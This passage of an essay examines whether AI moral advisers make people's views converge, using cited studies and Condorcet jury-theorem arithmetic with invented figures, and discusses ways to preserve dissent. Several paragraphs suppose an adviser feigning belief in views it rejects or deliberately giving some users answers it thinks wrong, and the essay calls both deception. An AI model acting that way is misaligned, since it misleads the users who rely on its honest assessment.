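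Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked at convergence between countries. International surveys ask people to rate whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and euthanasia can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Vicario and colleagues put the same questions to a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, ten times in each language the surveys used, and compared its answers with those of people in each country.

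The model's answers varied with the language, but they placed Western and non-Western countries closer together than the surveys did. The distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger. On bribery, tax evasion and fare dodging, its answers condemned the act almost completely in every language, and more severely than people's did. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, they clustered in the range typical of Western countries. The exception was political violence, on which the model's answers varied more from country to country than people's did.

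If everyone adopted the model's answers, world opinion would converge on divorce and diverge on political violence. Vicario and colleagues did not study whether anyone adopts them. The model is also old by now, and users seldom ask a chatbot to rate divorce out of ten. The study measures how strongly an adviser could pull opinion in different countries, which helps predict where views would converge if the other steps in the argument held.

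### Advice that widens what people consider

Some evidence points the other way. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which people describe using chatbots to think through moral dilemmas. Several said this let them step back from their first emotional reaction and reflect more carefully. Others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs. People who post about such conversations probably either benefited from them or were alarmed by them, so their comments cannot show what usually happens.

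Maier and colleagues' chat records are better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to an adviser. People asked the AI system more questions, both factual and ethical, than they asked a human adviser. The AI system wrote about 525 words per conversation, against 65 from a human, and much more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. People who talked to it therefore had more to consider before deciding, though their decisions were much the same.

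The range of views an AI adviser offers also depends on how companies set it up. Russo and colleagues wrote prompts that listed the values people tend to mention on a given topic. These prompts made the values in the models' answers 13 per cent more diverse and closer to those of the forum's members. Wright and colleagues found that models made more varied claims when they drew on web pages than when they relied on their training, though the gain was greater for topics about the United States than for those about most other countries.

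Mill thought people needed someone who disagrees with them. But in Maier and colleagues' chats, hardly any of the human advisers challenged a user's plan outright, and none of the AI advisers did.

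## If the adviser is more reliable than most people, is dissent still worth having?

An adviser that makes people's moral views more alike does less harm if its views are usually right. Imagined figures can illustrate this, though nobody has measured the real ones. If the adviser answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, a mother who judges for herself answers 60 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on 42 questions in every 100. The adviser will be right on 36 of these and the mother on 6.

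So she does better to follow the adviser, even when she has thought hard and still disagrees. Her own opinion is also evidence, but it is weaker. She should overrule the adviser only when she has reason to think she is right more than nine times in ten, perhaps because she knows things about her son that she hasn't told the adviser.

The same reasoning applies to everyone whose judgment is worse than the adviser's. Over many questions, people who judge alone will be wrong 40 times in 100, and people who follow the adviser will be wrong 10 times. Much of the harm from those mistakes falls on other people, especially children. A mother who insists on working everything out for herself is like Enoch's voter, who takes a greater risk of harming others because he wants to understand.

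### A town whose members all improve

In 1785 Condorcet published a theorem about juries that makes deference look less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains it by comparing each voter to a coin weighted towards the truth. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent. Then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. If 101 people are each right 60 per cent of the time, usually about 61 will be right, and seldom fewer than the 51 needed for a majority.

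The table shows what happens when some of the 101 adopt the adviser's answer instead of their own. The percentages come from applying the binomial formula to the invented figures above. The formula gives the chance of each possible number of right answers.

| People who follow the adviser | Majority right when the adviser is right | Majority right when the adviser is wrong | Majority right overall |
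|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99% | 81% | 98% |
| 20 | over 99% | 34% | 93% |
| 30 | over 99% | 3% | 90% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With 20 followers, the town is nearly certain to be right if the adviser is right, because only 31 of the other 81 people need to judge correctly. If the adviser is wrong, 51 of the 81 must judge correctly, which happens only about a third of the time. Each person who starts following the adviser becomes much more reliable, but if everyone does, the majority's reliability falls from 98 to 90 per cent.

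Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, discusses models in which voters sometimes copy an "opinion leader" and otherwise use their own judgment. If voters are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a very large town will almost certainly be right as long as fewer than one in six follow the leader. At one in six, 60 per cent of the remaining five sixths judge correctly for themselves, which is exactly half of the town. With any more followers, they can no longer outvote a mistaken leader. So little copying would be hard to notice, because Karge shows that when the leader is only as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is the square of the share who follow, which here is one thirty-sixth, or about 0.03.

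A few followers do no harm, and five are slightly better than none. The adviser's word is slightly stronger evidence than the agreement of five independent neighbours, so a sensible town would give it about that much weight. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that some deference to opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable. The danger is that too many people will follow a leader who is usually right, because they have the most reason to follow such a leader. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) concludes that good leaders may therefore harm a democracy that relies on its voters' collective judgment, while bad leaders may benefit it.

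The town benefits from having a majority that is right 98 per cent of the time only if the parents act on the majority's answer. If each acts on her own opinion instead, she will still go wrong 40 times in 100, and would do better to follow the adviser. The parents would do best to make up their own minds first, count the answers and then act on the result. A mother who does this adds her own judgment to the count, which she could not do by deferring. Hazlett, in *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, makes a similar point against the charge that people who prefer to judge for themselves are selfish.

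### Mistakes that everyone shares

The 98 per cent figure depends on the townspeople's mistakes being independent. Even with a secret ballot, people who have never met can make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or grown up with the same assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls such influences common causes, and rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible.

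Suppose the truth is fairly clear on 80 of every 100 questions, and each person is right about those 70 per cent of the time. On the other 20, everybody has the same prejudice, and each person is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority of the 101 will almost always be right about the clear questions and almost never about the others, so its overall reliability is 80 per cent. The adviser is now more reliable than the majority as well as each person.

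People often share moral mistakes. Condorcet and many other educated opponents of slavery thought that slaves should wait for their freedom. A town whose members share a prejudice could learn a great deal from an adviser that lacked it.

However, an adviser that learned from people's writing may have picked up some of their prejudices. Suppose it is right about all the clear questions and half of the difficult ones, which again makes it right 90 per cent of the time. On the ten questions in 100 that it gets wrong, four people in five would have been wrong without it, so a majority vote would not correct the mistake. About 20 of the 101 people would have held the right view, but none will if everyone defers to the adviser.

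Those 20 people make no difference to Condorcet's calculation, because they lose the vote. But his theorem describes a single vote, after which nobody learns anything. Quakers who opposed slavery were in the minority for about seventy years before their Yearly Meeting began to act against slaveholders. If they had deferred to the majority in 1688, or to an adviser that agreed with it, nobody would have been left to persuade the others later. So the jury theorem is a good reason to keep independent judges when people's mistakes are unrelated, but when their mistakes are shared, the better reason is Mill's, that somebody has to hold the neglected view before anyone else can learn from it.

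### How would anyone find out that the adviser was wrong?

A town could check the adviser by asking people who still judge for themselves. Suppose first that their mistakes are independent. If a majority of 101 such people disagrees with the adviser, the majority is right about five times in six, so the town should take the disagreement seriously. If only 11 people still judge for themselves, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time overall, but wrong about three times in four when it disagrees with the adviser, so the town would be sensible to ignore the disagreement. The independent judges lose their value as a check as their number falls, even though each judges as well as before.

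People who stop working out moral questions for themselves may also lose the skill, as Landes and colleagues fear. If each person's reliability fell from 60 to 50 per cent, a majority would do no better than a coin toss, however many people voted.

Researchers could also test the adviser, but they need to know the right answers to mark its work. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 tested how well the model's answers matched some standard, such as the judgments of experts or of people recruited online. Where reasonable people disagree, such a standard may record only one side's opinion. Only 10 papers assessed whether an answer was reasonable, whether or not it matched the standard. Nearly all the papers also used descriptions in which somebody had already picked out the morally important facts.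 A mother who asks about her son may leave out the fact that matters most, and few of these tests would show whether the adviser would ask for it.

A reliability figure like 90 per cent is much harder to establish for moral advice than for medical advice. Deference would also inflate the adviser's score. If researchers compare its answers with the opinions of people who got those opinions from it, it will score close to 100 per cent whether or not it is right.

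Another warning sign is too little disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent advisers would visibly split, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel will split on about 61 per cent of questions. These splits may confuse users, although nothing has gone wrong. If 20 chatbots hardly ever split on hard questions, their errors are probably correlated, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. This shortage of splits, which the paper calls a "dissent deficit", can show that the advisers are not independent, but not which of their answers are wrong.

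### Mistakes that last

People can often correct a mistake once they discover it. If the adviser wrongly persuades a town to ban a harmless custom, the town can lift the ban later. But nobody can bring back an executed prisoner or give someone back their childhood. If a people gives up its way of raising children because the adviser disapproves, two generations later there may be nobody who remembers how it worked.

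Deference makes some mistakes last longer, because the people who would have noticed them are deferring too. If everybody judged badly but differently, someone would at least be doing the right thing, and the others could copy them. People therefore have a reason to rely less on the adviser when a decision is hard to reverse. The average number of mistakes is a poor guide for such decisions, because a few lasting mistakes can do more harm than many brief ones.

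However, if the adviser is right to condemn a cruel practice and the town waits to be sure, the people who suffer in the meantime also lose years they cannot get back. The reason to wait is stronger when following the advice would do something new and permanent to people than when it would stop something that may already be harming them.

### An adviser that argues several sides

Perhaps the adviser could supply the missing disagreement by giving each person the best arguments for several views. AI systems do not usually do this unless asked. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) tested ten models on requests that have many good answers. When asked to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6 per cent of the people on the relevant Wikipedia page, and most often chose Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are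 infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although at least 200 others exist.

Users could get more variety by asking for it. In tests on a range of professions, ten ordinary requests for a story about a well-known person in some field produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. When users instead asked for someone new each time, a typical model produced over 80 more names across the different requests, and when they asked for several people at once, it produced 51 more. But when asked repeatedly for new names, the models often repeated names, and 71 per cent of the names from one model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

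Kirsten and colleagues did not test moral questions, where nobody has a list of all the reasonable answers. But their results suggest that an adviser may know many more views than it normally mentions, and that people who never ask for alternatives will not hear them. A mother who is content with her opinion of smacking, for example, has little reason to ask.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a prototype based on Mill's arguments that makes disagreement the purpose of the conversation. The user picks a divisive subject, such as abortion or immigration, and explains what she believes, why, and how strongly. The system summarises her view and asks her to confirm or correct it. An AI agent then writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's main values and the commitments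 they will not give up. Another agent argues with the user from this profile. Because the profile is fixed before the argument starts, the opponent is less likely to drift towards the user's opinion to please her. Afterwards she gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed and differed.

CONSIDER is meant to help users understand their own values, not to bring them closer to the middle or tell them who is right, so it serves Mill's third and fourth grounds more than his first. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether it improves anyone's understanding. They warn that users may come to prefer it to arguing with people, may treat the argument as a contest, or may leave more convinced than before. The opposing views may also come from a narrow range, so users think they have heard every side when they have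 not.

Mill wanted opponents who believe what they say. Whether an AI system believes anything is disputed, but it can at least argue for the answer it rates as most likely to be right. It can therefore offer something like earnest opposition to people who reject its verdict, but only a devil's advocate to people who accept it. The majority, who most need a strong opponent on Mill's account, would then face the weaker one. Experiments on assigned dissent suggest that people think harder when they take a dissenter to be sincere, so the adviser could hide the difference by pretending to believe the other side. But then it would be deceiving its users about what it thinks likely.

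### Different answers for different people

An adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time could give everyone the right answer to 90 questions in every 100 and the wrong answer to the other ten. Or it could answer each question correctly for 90 users in every 100 and wrongly for the other ten. Each user would get the right answer equally often, but asking a few neighbours what the adviser had told them would help people find the right answer only in the second case. Random variation in a chatbot's answers therefore gives a town some protection if people compare those answers, but not against mistakes the chatbot makes consistently because of its training.

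The adviser could vary its answers on purpose, but if it thinks smacking is probably wrong and tells some parents that smacking is right, it is lying to them. It could honestly tell everyone that its answer has a 90% chance of being right and let them decide what to do. Some people would then reject the answer, but most would reasonably follow it.

An adviser could also give people different answers because their values differ. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a personal adviser called iSAGE. It would learn a user's values from material she chose, such as her reflections on moral questions and records of her past decisions, and act as a "digital ethical twin" that helps her see what she cares about and how that is changing. Nobody had built it when they wrote.

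If every parent had such an adviser, the town would probably keep most of the variety it already had. The answers could be honest too, if each parent understood that the adviser was telling her what followed from her own values. But a twin would be poor at challenging those values. A slaveholder's twin would have learned its values from him, and might help him become a more consistent slaveholder. This arrangement preserves dissent without giving anybody a reason to listen to it. The variety would also depend on one company's method of working out what people value, and any fault in that method would affect everyone.

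### Asking some people to try something else

The adviser might instead act as Kitcher's philosopher-monarch and ask some people to try the view it thinks less likely. *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks 2010) studies bandit problems in which some learners keep trying a favourite option for a while, though less and less often, even when another looks better. An adviser that could see the whole group might ask different people to favour different options.

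Sincerity matters less here because the volunteers could pursue the view without believing it, and the adviser could tell them honestly what it thinks their chances are.

Suppose 100 families face the same question for fifty years, and the adviser has a 90 per cent chance of being right. In the table, a wrong year is one family acting wrongly for one year. The last column averages the results for a right adviser and a wrong one, weighted by the chance of each.

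| What the town does | Wrong years if the adviser is right | Wrong years if the adviser is wrong | Expected wrong years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the adviser | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Ten families do the opposite for ten years, which settles the question | 100 | 900 | 180 |
| They do so for ten years, settle nothing and return to the adviser's view | 100 | 4,900 | 580 |
| They do so for all fifty years and settle nothing | 500 | 4,500 | 900 |

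A trial that settles the question is much better than unanimous deference, but a trial that settles nothing is worse. On these figures, a ten-year trial is worth running if it has more than a one in five chance of settling the question. Medical researchers often expect much better odds. In morals the odds may be worse, because people disagree about what the results show, and a minority could dissent for fifty years without teaching the others anything.

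The table also counts every wrong year as equally bad, no matter who suffers it. The volunteers' children bear most of the risk, so the trial is easier to justify when the volunteers only give something up, as Benjamin Lay did. People can still argue for other views without acting on them, but the town will then learn less.

The adviser should not be the only judge of the trial. If it chose the alternatives, collected the results and declared the trial over, a mistake in its values could affect every stage. Other people would need to be able to propose alternatives and examine the results for themselves.

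How the town finds its volunteers also matters. Parents who already doubt the adviser would be the most willing, and they would be the earnest opponents Mill wanted. But they may differ from other parents in other ways, so their children might do well or badly for reasons unrelated to smacking. Choosing families by lot would make the comparison fairer, but few of them would believe in what they were doing, and some would quietly go back to following the adviser.
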